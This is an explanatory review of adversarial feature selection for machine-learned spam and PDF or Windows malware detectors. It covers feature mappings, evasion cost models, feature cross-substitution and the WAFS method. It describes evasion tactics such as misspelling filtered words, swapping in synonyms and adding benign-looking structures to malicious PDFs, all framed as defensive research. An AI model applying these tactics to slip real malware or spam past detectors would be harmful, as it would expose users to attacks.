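# Choosing malware and spam detector features that attackers cannot cheaply change

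## How detectors use features and how attackers change them

Adversarial feature selection means choosing what a learned detector measures by considering how attackers could respond, as well as accuracy. These detectors learn from labelled examples to tell spam from ordinary email, or malicious software (malware) from harmless files. Each detector labels a message or file as malicious or benign using only a list of measured properties, known as features. An attacker who can change those features and keep the attack working can therefore change the label. A malware writer can easily change some features, such as the author's name stored in a document, but others are harder to change because the attack depends on them.

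### From a file to a list of numbers

Spam filters, the clearest example, check each email against a fixed dictionary and record 1 for each word the email contains and 0 for each word it does not. With the dictionary "cheap, pills, meeting, regards", an email that offers cheap pills becomes the list 1, 1, 0, 0. A spammer can change these values in either direction, as Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*. Misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" turns a 1 into a 0, and adding words that are common in ordinary email turns 0s into 1s, while the recipient can still read the advertisement.

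A PDF takes more work because its structure matters more than its text. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes four parts of the file: a header that gives the format version, a body that holds objects such as pages, images and scripts, a cross-reference table that gives each object's position in the file, and a trailer that gives the viewer's starting point. Many objects are dictionaries, which are sets of named entries. An entry's value can be another dictionary or a reference to an object elsewhere in the file. Following the names from the first object, the Catalog, produces a tree. A structural path is the chain of names from the Catalog to one end point of that tree.

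Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, illustrate this with a two-page file. Its Catalog has a Pages entry, which leads to the page count, and an OpenAction entry, which sets what the viewer does when the document opens, in this case running a script that displays "Hello!". The file's structural paths include /Pages/Count, /OpenAction/S (which marks the action as JavaScript) and /OpenAction/JS (the script itself). If an attacker replaces the greeting with code that exploits a flaw in the viewer, the paths do not change.

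Šrndić and Laskov's detector based on this idea, called SL2013 in later papers, records only whether each path is present. Their collection of 658,763 files contained over 9 million distinct paths, and they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Other PDF detectors count keywords such as /JavaScript. PDFrate, which many attack papers have targeted, has 202 features, including such counts and the length of the author field.

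Windows programs use operating system functions to do things like open a file or contact a server, and they usually contain a list of the functions they import. Detectors can use the names on this list as features. EMBER, the most widely used feature format, combines them with header fields, text strings, and a count of how often each byte value occurs (*RawMal-TF*, 2025). Its latest version, released in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers.

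### From the list to a label

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between malicious and benign examples so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible, and a kernel function lets that boundary curve. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which tests one feature at a time.

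In this example, a linear classifier uses six structural paths to score the small PDF, whose greeting has now been replaced by an exploit. The weights below are invented, but their signs follow Šrndić and Laskov's published lists of paths typical of malicious and of benign files.

| Structural path | Present in the malicious file | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | 1 | +2 |
| /OpenAction/S | 1 | +1 |
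| /AcroForm/XFA | 0 | +1.5 |
| /Pages/Count | 1 | −0.5 |
| /Metadata | 0 | −1 |
| /PageLayout | 0 | −1 |

The total is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. With a threshold of 1, the classifier labels the file malicious.

Real detectors start with far more than six candidate features, and feature selection keeps only some of them. Filter methods score features without using the classifier, for example by how strongly a feature's value is associated with the label. Wrapper methods retrain the classifier on each candidate subset and keep the subset that performs best. Embedded methods select features during training, for instance by pushing the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In their usual forms, all three aim at accuracy, or a stand-in for it, on data that nobody has tampered with. Šrndić and Laskov considered the attacker at this step. They ignored the labels when they cut down their 9 million paths,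 because an attacker could easily evade a detector built on only the most informative features by adding the ones that indicate a benign file.

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by its true positive rate, the share of malicious items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of benign items it wrongly flags. In Šrndić and Laskov's main laboratory test, the SVM caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised ten false alarms on about 90,000 benign ones. Raising the detection threshold lowers both rates, so researchers often plot one against the other over all thresholds and report the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect. AUC includes thresholds that no one would use, such as one that blocks a tenth of legitimate files, so many security papers also give the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%.

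### Two spaces and no road back

None of those figures involves an opponent who reacts. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious item after the detector has finished training, so that the detector labels it benign. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish two places to make the change. The problem space contains the actual emails, documents and programs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that represent them. A feature mapping φ converts a file z into the list the detector receives, x = φ(z).

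A realizable attack, also known as a problem-space attack, edits the file. It succeeds only if the detector labels the new file benign and the new file still does its harm. A feature-space attack edits the feature values in x directly. It produces no file, so no one can run the result to check whether the malware still works.

An attacker who first finds the best altered feature list may be unable to build a working file that matches it. The mapping from files to lists discards information, so many files share one list. The PDF that says "Hello!" and the PDF that carries an exploit have identical structural paths, and a count of byte values doesn't record the order of the bytes. Some lists correspond to no file at all. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a list in which a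 PDF has gained an object and become smaller. Adding an object makes a file larger, so an attacker who changes nothing else cannot produce that combination.

Images are easier to attack in this respect, because an attacker can set each pixel independently and calculate which way to change it. The mapping from software to features is not smooth, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient from the classifier's score back to the program's code. Edits to real files also tend to alter features that the attacker did not mean to change, because borrowed code needs its own supporting parts. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading Android malware detectors, still starts from it.

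Attackers therefore start with working malware, make edits whose effect on the features they know or can measure, then extract the features again and see whether the label has changed. They also need to check that the edited malware still works. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. They often open the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that reports whether malicious behaviour occurred.

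Feature-space attacks remain popular because they are fast and suit standard optimisation methods, and they give some information about real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real files impose. However, a feature-space attack does not guarantee a realizable one, because there may be no working file with the altered features that fool the classifier.

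### What a change costs

Most of this research uses one model of the attacker. Write g for the classifier's score, set so that a negative score means benign, and c(x′, x) for the cost of turning the list x into x′. The attacker then solves:

minimise c(x′, x) subject to g(x′) < 0

The attacker looks for the smallest change that gets a malicious item labeled benign. For yes/no features, the size of a change is usually the number of features changed, known as the Hamming distance. For counts, it is typically the sum of the differences or of their squares. The classifier's hardness of evasion is the average size of this smallest change over all malicious items, and defenders want it to be high.

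For spam, the model is a fair approximation, since the Hamming distance is roughly the number of words the spammer has to alter. It fails on the small PDF. The evasion with the fewest changes deletes one feature, /OpenAction/JS, which lowers the total from 2.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1. But that path was the exploit, so deleting it disarms the malware. Adding /Metadata and /PageLayout also lowers the total to 0.5 and leaves the script intact, but the model ranks this working evasion second because it takes two changes.

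The opposite error is just as easy to produce. An attacker can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, which changes its features a lot but not its behaviour. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), inserting pages from a benign document can raise PDFrate's page count to the largest integer the system can store, and many other counts change with it. This counts as an enormous change in the model, though it is a routine edit for the attacker.

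Distance in feature space is thus a poor measure of an attacker's effort, and a defender who relies on it can prepare for files that no longer work while neglecting ones that do. Constraining the simulated changes partly fixes this. Software can update a PDF by appending new objects to the end, but removing an object can corrupt the file's structure, so Zhang and colleagues let feature values rise but never fall when they simulate attacks on PDFs. In the small example, this rule forbids deleting the script, and the smallest remaining change that evades the detector produces a working file.

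How safe the rule is depends on what attackers can do. Šrndić and Laskov also assumed an attacker who only adds features, and acknowledged that they could not verify this. They took the file that their classifier rated most confidently benign and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. Against an SVM with a curved boundary, the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30, while against a linear SVM the same change cut accuracy to about 50%. The first result is limited evidence of resistance, because the test edited feature lists rather than real PDFs and only added features. Tong and colleagues later tested SL2013, which uses the curved boundary, with an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs, and most of the malicious files got through. They propose telling the model which features are conserved, meaning that an attacker cannot change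 them in isolation without breaking the malicious function.

### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the simulated attacker knows. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the feature set and the trained classifier. This scenario is rare in practice, but it shows the worst damage to expect. It is still plausible when a detector runs on customers' computers, because a patient attacker can extract the model from them.

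An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features but not the trained classifier. The attacker usually collects similar files, trains a substitute classifier on them and attacks that. The real detector may still catch a file that barely evades the substitute, so the attacker seeks the most benign score within a fixed limit on changes, instead of the smallest change that works. Some papers also describe "zero-knowledge" attackers. Maiorca and colleagues note that the name exaggerates, because such attackers can usually submit files and see the verdicts, and they know roughly what kind of feature a PDF detector uses.

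Researchers measure a detector's evasion robustness as the share of malicious test files for which a given attack fails, so 100% means that no file evaded detection. Because the score applies only to that attack, a detector can score near 100% against an attacker who only inserts objects and do badly against one who deletes them.

Features that attackers cannot easily change would make all of these attacks somewhat less effective, whatever the attacker knows. An analyst who understands a file format can identify a few such features by hand, but cannot do this for thousands of features or repeat the work each time the format or the malware changes. Can a procedure find these features automatically, and do detectors that rely on them still catch malware after attackers modify the actual files to evade them?

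## Spam filters that became easier to evade when features were dropped

Designers of spam filters usually drop words that add little accuracy, because a smaller filter runs faster and is less likely to overfit its training emails. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argued that this helps spammers, who can often replace a word the filter checks with one it ignores, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance". They called this tactic feature cross-substitution. It also works outside text, as when a malicious script copies a file with the Unix command cat instead of cp.

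### A spammer with two budgets

Li and Vorobeychik treat each spam message in the training data as one attacker's ideal message, the one the attacker would send if there were no filter. As in the general model of evasion, the attacker looks for the smallest change that gets the message past the filter, but here the attacker has two budgets. The cost budget limits how far the message can move from the ideal before it stops serving its purpose. The query budget limits how many versions the attacker can try, since each try means sending a real batch of email. If the best version found within the query budget exceeds the cost budget, the attacker gives up and sends the ideal message unchanged.

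The simulated attacker's search extends an algorithm from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005). The search starts from an ordinary email that passes the filter and changes its features one at a time to match the ideal spam, undoing any change that gets the message blocked. The final message passes the filter and is as close to the ideal spam as the search could make it.

Lowd and Meek also supplied the usual measure of cost:

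c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᴬᵢ|

Here xᴬ is the ideal message, x′ is the altered one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For yes/no features with every aᵢ set to 1, the total cost is the Hamming distance between the two messages. Replacing "money" with "cash" then costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears.

Li and Vorobeychik gave each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, the set of features that can stand in for it, and changed the cost to:

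c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᴬᵢ|

The minimum is taken over the features j in Fᵢ whose values the attacker has changed. The ideal message contains "money" and the altered one contains "cash" instead, so the term for "money" is |1 − 1| = 0, with "cash" as j. The term for "cash" is also 0, because the ideal message lacks "cash" and the altered one lacks "money". The swap therefore adds 0 to the total, while deleting "money" without a replacement adds 1.

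The table below uses invented weights to show how this affects a filter that has lost some of its features. One filter checks six words, and the other only four because its designer dropped "cash" and "claerance" as rare.

| Word | Weight in six-word filter | Weight in four-word filter | Ideal message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | +2 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| cash | +1.5 | not checked | 0 | 1 |
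| clearance | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| claerance | +1 | not checked | 0 | 1 |
| pills | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| meeting | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both filters block messages that score 1.5 or more, and both give the ideal message a score of 4.5. The altered message scores 3.5 on the six-word filter, which blocks it, and 1 on the four-word filter, which lets it through. Over all six words, the two swaps have a cost of 4 under the distance-based formula and 0 under the equivalence-based one.

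Suppose the spammer's cost budget is 1. Under the distance-based cost, the lowest-cost way past the four-word filter is to delete "money" and "clearance". This costs 2, so the model predicts that the spammer will give up. Under the equivalence-based cost, the spammer can evade the filter at a cost of 0. A designer who relied on the distance-based cost would wrongly conclude that the smaller filter was safe.

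### Testing filters of different sizes

Li and Vorobeychik then trained filters with different numbers of features and attacked each one. They ranked words by the difference between their frequency in spam and in ordinary mail, and kept the highest-ranked. In each of five rounds, they used 3,172 training and 2,000 test messages, half of them spam, from the Enron collection, which contains emails from the energy company of that name. They kept 5 to 1,000 features for Enron, 5 to 500 for Ling-spam, which mixes spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list, and 5 to 200 for a set of internet advertisements. They trained four classifiers on each collection: an SVM with a straight boundary, an SVM with a curved one, a neural network, and Naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence.

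Without an attacker, the error rate was lowest at a certain number of features, which a designer would normally choose. When the simulated spammers responded to the filter, the error rate tended to be lowest with more features, under either cost formula. When spam made up much of the traffic, evasion could account for most of the errors.

The evidence for this shift is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the public reviews from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer could not see a shift in most of the plots and doubted that the effect existed. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves are nearly flat around the minimum, that they had marked the smallest number of features that reached it, and that they did not claim the shift always occurs. On a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can move the marked point a long way, so the size of the shift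 means little.

They also conceded that substitution had a smaller effect when they allowed changes of only one or two letters. Substitution mattered most at a cost budget of 5, since spammers with very small budgets could do little and those with large budgets could evade the filter without it. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), the journal version of the work, test error on Enron rose as they widened the classes to allow changes of up to three and then four letters.

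Another experiment supports larger feature sets more clearly. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trained filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They compared a linear SVM with logistic regression, another linear classifier, using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. Their attacker knew every weight and changed the most heavily weighted words first. The eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every number of changes, but changing 30 to 50 words was still enough to get all the spam past any of the filters.

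Biggio and colleagues' spammers had no free substitutes, so small feature sets must be weak for another reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker may need fewer changes when the classifier uses fewer features. A spammer is also likely to need fewer changes when weight evenness is lower. This measure of how the classifier spreads its weights ranges from 0, when one feature carries all the weight, to 1, when all features carry the same weight.

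*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports a similar pattern for neural networks that detect malware. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the networks used very few features, chosen from those least informative about the label, and between 70.1% and 87.6% of the time with larger sets. The paper attributes this to each feature having more influence on the label when there are fewer of them. However, some networks that kept the most informative features were harder to fool, so it also matters which features are dropped.

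### Two remedies

Li and Vorobeychik's simpler remedy is to make one feature from each equivalence class. The feature records whether any member of the class is present or, for word counts, the total count of all members. In the example above, "money or cash" and "clearance or claerance" become two features, so the altered message has the same feature values as the original. Later work on malware merges interchangeable Windows functions in the same way.

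On Enron, this method often made far fewer errors under attack than two versions of a leading game-based method of the time. It did relatively badly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM made few errors. Merging words loses information. For example, a rule that groups words within two letters of each other puts "cash" with "case", a common term among linguists. The method works only if someone can list the substitutes in advance.

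Their other remedy keeps the original features and trains the filter against the spammers' expected responses. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The filter's designer chooses the weights w, then each spammer sends the best message for those weights. The designer solves:

minimise over w: α Σ_benign ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ_malicious ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ‖w‖₁

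The loss ℓ is zero for a message that falls on the correct side of the boundary by a clear margin, and it grows as the message moves towards the boundary and further onto the wrong side. F(x; w) is the message that a spammer with ideal message x sends to a filter with weights w, and α sets the balance between blocking legitimate mail and missing spam. The last term, the l1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes weak weights to exactly zero, which makes this an embedded method. Dropping a feature lowers the formula's total only if it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the loss from errors, including those caused by evasion.

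Changing w changes every spammer's response, so ordinary training methods cannot solve this problem. Li and Vorobeychik rewrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes/no variables represent which response each spammer chooses and whether the filter would pass it. The number of constraints in the full program doubles with every added feature, so they grouped the spam into 100 clusters and began with a few random responses. They solved the program, added the spammers' best responses to the resulting filter, and repeated both steps until no new responses appeared.

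This method had the lowest error on all three collections, both when spammers had a cost budget of 5 with 5 queries and when they had a cost budget of 20 with 10 queries. Li and Vorobeychik present the gains as curves and do not give a summary percentage. On all three collections, the trained filter kept more features when the spammers had more queries. This result supports their argument better than the marked minimums do, because it does not depend on where a flat curve reaches its lowest point. However, the test spammers behaved just as the training method assumed.

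A faster method soon replaced the exact one, which could handle only 10 to 30 features according to Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016). In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, they proposed attacking the filter, adding the successful evasions to the training data, and retraining until no new evasions appeared. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds. The method did nearly as well as the exact one on 30 Enron features, and it also worked with 2,000.

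### Why some studies found that fewer features help

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that irrelevant features let noise in the training data shift the classifier's boundary away from the true one, that attackers exploit the gap, and that removing those features should shrink it. They tested logistic regression with an l1 penalty on images of handwritten 7s and 9s, on ransomware and on malicious PDFs. For each classifier, they calculated the smallest change to the feature values that would flip the label.

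Bao and colleagues' raw results partly agree with those of Li and Vorobeychik. On the digits, the total change needed to fool a classifier with all 784 pixels was three times the change needed with only 10. Bao and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because an input with 10 features has less to change, so they divided each total by the largest change possible for that number of features. After this adjustment, the 10-pixel classifier was more robust, though its accuracy was about 4.5% lower. On PDFs, cutting the number of keywords from 114 to 10 raised their robustness score by about 70% and lowered accuracy by 0.3%.

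The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how to measure an attacker's effort. Suppose a spammer must change 5 words to beat a filter that checks 10, and 15 words to beat a filter that checks 1,000. The adjusted measure gives 50% for the small filter and 1.5% for the large one, although the small filter takes a third as many changes to beat. For spam, the raw count is closer to the attacker's actual effort. The adjusted measure makes more sense for images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly and wants no single change to stand out. The largest change to any one pixel, which needs no adjustment, was ten times as large for the 10-pixel classifier. Bao and colleagues also found that altered inputs differed more from genuine ones when there were fewer features, which could help a separate detector catch them.

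How each study chose its features also matters. Bao and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for using filter and wrapper methods, which often give a less accurate model than the l1 penalty does. But when several features carry much the same information, the l1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. In spam, the dropped features may be synonyms of the one kept, so a spammer could replace "money" with "cash" to evade the filter. Bao and colleagues assume that dropped features are of little use to an attacker, and they treat misspellings such as "prof1t" as a separate problem, caused by a poor initial list of features. Their simulated attacks change only the remaining features, so they could not reveal the weakness to synonyms.

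The other studies on this side have similar limits. Bao and colleagues cite Wang, Liu and Chawla, who found in 2014 that classifiers with an l1 penalty lost accuracy more slowly under attack than those with a penalty on squared weights. But the simulated attacker picked random features to change. They also cite Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, who in 2017 used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the original features with a smaller number of weighted combinations. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar case for image classifiers, using a sparse form of PCA. A classifier that uses ordinary PCA still reads every original feature, so its gains don't come from ignoring any of them.

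Whether reducing features helps or hurts can also depend on the classifier and the kind of attack. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested four ways of reducing features with five classifiers on more than 11,000 samples. All four helped an SVM keep its accuracy under every attack tested. None consistently helped a random forest, and PCA made a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by its most similar training examples, much weaker against one attack. The attacks tampered with the training data or added the same number to every feature. None involved searching for the easiest set of edits, so the study does not settle the question for spam.

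### How people edit spam

The attackers in all of these experiments are algorithms. To see how people evade filters, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*. In each task, a participant received one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to get an edited version past a Naive Bayes filter that checked 500 words. Participants earned between $1 and $5, with more for versions that stayed closer to the original. Ke and colleagues measured closeness with the distance-based cost in some tasks and the equivalence-based cost in others, without telling participants which. In some tasks, the filter also gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time.

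Synonyms, which a designer might expect people to use, made up less than 3% of edits, while replacing one or two characters in a word made up more than 45%. Some of those replacements swapped one ordinary word for another that happened to differ by a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-character replacements produced strings that are not in the dictionary. With the accurate filter, average scores were 30.1 under the equivalence-based cost and 24.0 under the distance-based one. With the noisy filter, the difference almost disappeared.

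Emails were harder to get past the filter when it checked a larger share of their words. In a statistical model of the noisy-filter tasks, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block a submission. This agrees with the simulations, but Ke and colleagues compared ten emails that may also have differed in other ways, and did not vary the filter's size.

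Human participants were much less efficient than the simulated attackers. They made nearly 48 edits per submission against the accurate filter, which still blocked 77% of their attempts. Li and colleagues concluded from the same data that optimised attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. However, the participants were not spammers and had only 20 tries. Ke and colleagues assumed that evasion is mostly manual work, but an attacker who runs a search algorithm would come much closer to the simulated attackers' efficiency.

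The participants' misspellings show why a designer has to consider how easily an attacker could substitute something else for a feature before calling it hard to change. A spammer advertising loans may have to mention money but can write "m0ney", and a malicious script may have to copy a file but can do so without cp. Methods that simulate attacks to choose features, such as WAFS, can miss such substitutions if their formula for the attacker's effort leaves them out.

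## Choosing features by simulating attacks on each candidate set

Li and Vorobeychik's remedies for spam filters require a designer either to list substitutes in advance or to solve a large optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, 2016) kept the ordinary procedure for selecting features but changed how it scores each candidate set. Their method, wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS), trains a classifier on each set, simulates attacks on it, and gives higher scores to sets whose classifier is both accurate and hard to evade.

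### Scoring a candidate set

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a list θ represents each candidate set, with a 1 for every feature in the set and a 0 for every other feature. To keep m features, a designer solves:

maximise over θ: G(θ) + λS(θ) subject to Σₖ θₖ = m

G is the classifier's expected performance on data that nobody has tampered with. In the experiments it is accuracy, the share of items that a classifier trained on the kept features labels correctly. S is the hardness of evasion:

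S(θ) = average over malicious items x of c(x*, x)

The list x describes the malicious item using only the kept features, and x* is the closest such list that the classifier labels benign. The parameter λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a classifier that is harder to evade.

Accuracy never exceeds 1, but S has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of features. With a fixed λ, hardness of evasion would therefore count for more as the set grew. WAFS avoids this by dividing λ by the largest S among the candidates it is comparing, so the candidate that is hardest to evade always gains λ and the others gain in proportion to their S.

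Suppose λ is 0.5 and the larger S of two candidate sets is 3. The rescaled λ is then 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

| Candidate set | Accuracy (G) | Hardness (S) | Rescaled λ × S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.98 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.48 |

Ordinary wrapper selection would choose A for its accuracy, whereas WAFS chooses B, which is one percentage point less accurate but takes three times as many changes to evade.

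Hardness counts so heavily at this λ that B would still be chosen with an accuracy of 0.70, which would be useless in a spam filter. The candidates in a real run differ by only one feature, so their hardness should be much closer, but the designer still has to check λ against data. For spam, Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They chose 0.5 because they were willing to lose at most one percentage point of the true positive rate on unaltered email, measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

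### Building the set one feature at a time

There are more than 10¹⁰⁷ ways to keep 100 words out of 500, too many to score them all, so WAFS uses two standard shortcuts. Forward selection starts with no features. In each round it tries adding each remaining feature to the current set and keeps the one that gives the best total. Backward elimination starts with all the features and in each round drops the one whose removal leaves the best total.

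Both estimate G and S by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Neither shortcut revisits a decision, so the final set may not be the best one. For example, forward selection can miss two features that are useful only together, because adding either one alone does not improve the total.

The new part is the estimate of S, which requires an attack on each of these classifiers. If the classifier is linear and the attacker's cost is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists, a formula gives the answer directly:

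x′ = x − g(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of weights and g is the classifier's score. For a curved boundary, Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent, which takes repeated steps in the direction that lowers a quantity fastest. While the altered item still scores as malicious, each step lowers the score. Once the item scores as benign, each step reduces its distance from the original. If a step produces a value outside the permitted range, the search moves the item back inside. The search stops when the distance no longer shrinks by more than a tiny amount, or after a fixed number of steps.

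A search that starts from the malicious item can get stuck where the score is flat. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the search twice, once from the malicious item and once from the closest benign example, and keep whichever evasion is closer to the original. If neither run finds the closest evasion, the estimate of S is too high and the classifier looks safer than it is.

The search needs another adjustment for whole-number features, because a gradient step might remove 0.3 of a word. Checking every nearby list of feature values is too slow, since the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of features. Instead, the search picks the features with the largest gradients, tries changing each by one permitted step, and keeps the change that helps the attack most.

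For a linear spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights. In the earlier four-word example, the search deletes "money" and then "clearance", the two words with the largest weights, so the example email contributes 2 to the average.

The measure of attacker effort also affects which feature sets score best. Zhang and colleagues recommend the sum of absolute changes when an attacker would rather change a few features a lot, and straight-line distance when small changes to many features are easier. They used the sum of absolute changes in both experiments.

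The search needs a gradient, so it works for SVMs with smooth kernels and for neural networks but not for decision trees. This rules out random forests, which are common in malware detection and which Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

### Computing cost

Choosing 100 of 500 words by forward selection requires comparing 500 candidates in the first round, 499 in the second and 401 in the last, a total of 45,050. With five-fold cross-validation, that takes 225,250 trainings. Backward elimination would compare 120,200 candidates to reach the same size, so it suits designers who want to keep most of their features.

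Zhang and colleagues chose the SVM's regularisation parameter, which controls how heavily training penalises errors, from 21 values using a second five-fold cross-validation inside the first. Repeating this tuning for every candidate set would bring the total to nearly 24 million training runs.

WAFS needs as many trainings as ordinary wrapper selection, but it also simulates attacks. In the spam experiment, about 1,250 of the 2,500 training emails were spam, so attacking each of them once per candidate set takes about 56 million simulated attacks. Each attack is quick against a linear filter because the attacker simply changes the most heavily weighted words first. Attacks on curved boundaries are slower because every step requires a new gradient.

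Zhang and colleagues note that designers usually select features offline, so the extra time may not matter. That is reasonable for a few hundred features chosen once. But choosing 500 of the 2,568 features in the latest EMBER format for Windows programs would require comparing over 1.1 million candidate sets, and a designer might have to repeat the process as malware changes.

### Results on spam and PDF files

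Zhang and colleagues compared WAFS with ordinary wrapper selection, which used the same search but maximised only accuracy. The two experiments differed in most other respects.

| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 75,419 emails from the TREC 2007 benchmark | 11,584 files |
| Available features | 500 words, present or absent | Counts of 114 keywords |
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary (RBF kernel) |
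| Search | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Repetitions | 5 | 10 |
| Training and test items each time | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
| Attacker's limit | 20 words added or removed | 50 keywords added |

In both experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They simulated attackers with perfect knowledge and attackers with limited knowledge, who in the spam experiment trained their substitute classifier on only 500 emails. Each attacker looked for the most benign score it could reach within a fixed number of changes, and the researchers raised that limit step by step to see how quickly detection fell.

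On unaltered spam, the two methods did about equally well. Ordinary selection was occasionally better, but not significantly so at the 95% level. Under attack, WAFS was significantly better against both kinds of attacker for sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and spammers had to change more words to get past its filter. However, even an attacker with limited knowledge could evade detection almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

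The PDF results were similar but less certain. With feature sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords, WAFS usually detected more malicious files under attack and lost little accuracy when there was no attack. Detection rates varied so much between repetitions that only a few of the differences were significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. When the attacker had limited knowledge and added more than three keywords, WAFS was significantly better with feature sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, but not 91.

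Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to the small training sets and the curved boundary. The small test sets probably contributed too. If about half of the 500 test files were benign, a 1% false positive rate corresponds to only two or three files, so a few unusual documents could shift the threshold.

### Can a cheaper measure replace the attacks?

Most of WAFS's extra computation would be unnecessary if designers could judge a classifier's security without simulating attacks on it. Weight evenness was a candidate measure because designers can calculate it directly from a linear classifier's weights, but it had almost no correlation with hardness of evasion across the 200 linear classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on 200 examples each.

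They suggest that weight evenness fails because it ignores the data. For example, a filter might give ten words a weight of 1 each and block any email containing at least five of them. Its weights are even, but if most spam contains exactly five of the words, deleting one of them gets that spam past the filter.

Later work on Android malware supports this account. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) compares detectors' robustness with the evenness of several kinds of explanation for their decisions. Evenness correlated weakly with robustness for explanations that use only the gradient (the weights, in a linear classifier), but significantly for those that also use the app's feature values.

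In the PDF experiment, the sets that WAFS chose consisted mainly of keywords with higher counts in malicious files than in benign ones. This follows from the rule that the attacker could only add keywords, which let them add signs of a harmless file but not remove signs of malware. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed another shortcut, a filter method that favours features with low values in benign files and would need no trained classifier and no simulated attacks. Bao and colleagues likewise suggested removing only the features that indicate benign behaviour, and monotone classifiers for Windows programs apply the same principle to training.

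### Limits of the evidence

All the attacks took place in feature space, and nobody built an altered PDF or checked that one still worked. This matters more for PDFs than for spam, because the least-altered feature list the search finds may not match any real PDF. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the simulated attacker to a fixed set of edits that people can make to real malware. This might miss some attacks, but it would guarantee that each simulated attack corresponds to a real file.

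The limit of 50 added keywords is also unrealistic, since an attacker can add far more to a PDF with little extra effort.

The PDF results seem to identify features that resist manipulation mainly because of the rule that attackers can only add objects. The researchers based that rule on their knowledge of the file format, and WAFS selected the keywords that benefited from it. If the rule is wrong, the security estimate is wrong too, and those keywords might offer little protection against an attack that also deletes objects, such as Tong and colleagues' attack on SL2013.

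No such rule applied to spam. Every word change counted equally, so S measured only the number of words a spammer had to change, regardless of how hard each word was to do without. Spreading the decision over more words raises S even if the spammer can easily replace each one.

Suppose the designer of the four-word filter could also include "cash" and "claerance". The smallest evasion would still be to delete "money" and "clearance", so the email's hardness would be 2 with or without the extra words. Hardness would therefore not lead WAFS to include them, even though they would stop a spammer who used them to replace "money" and "clearance".

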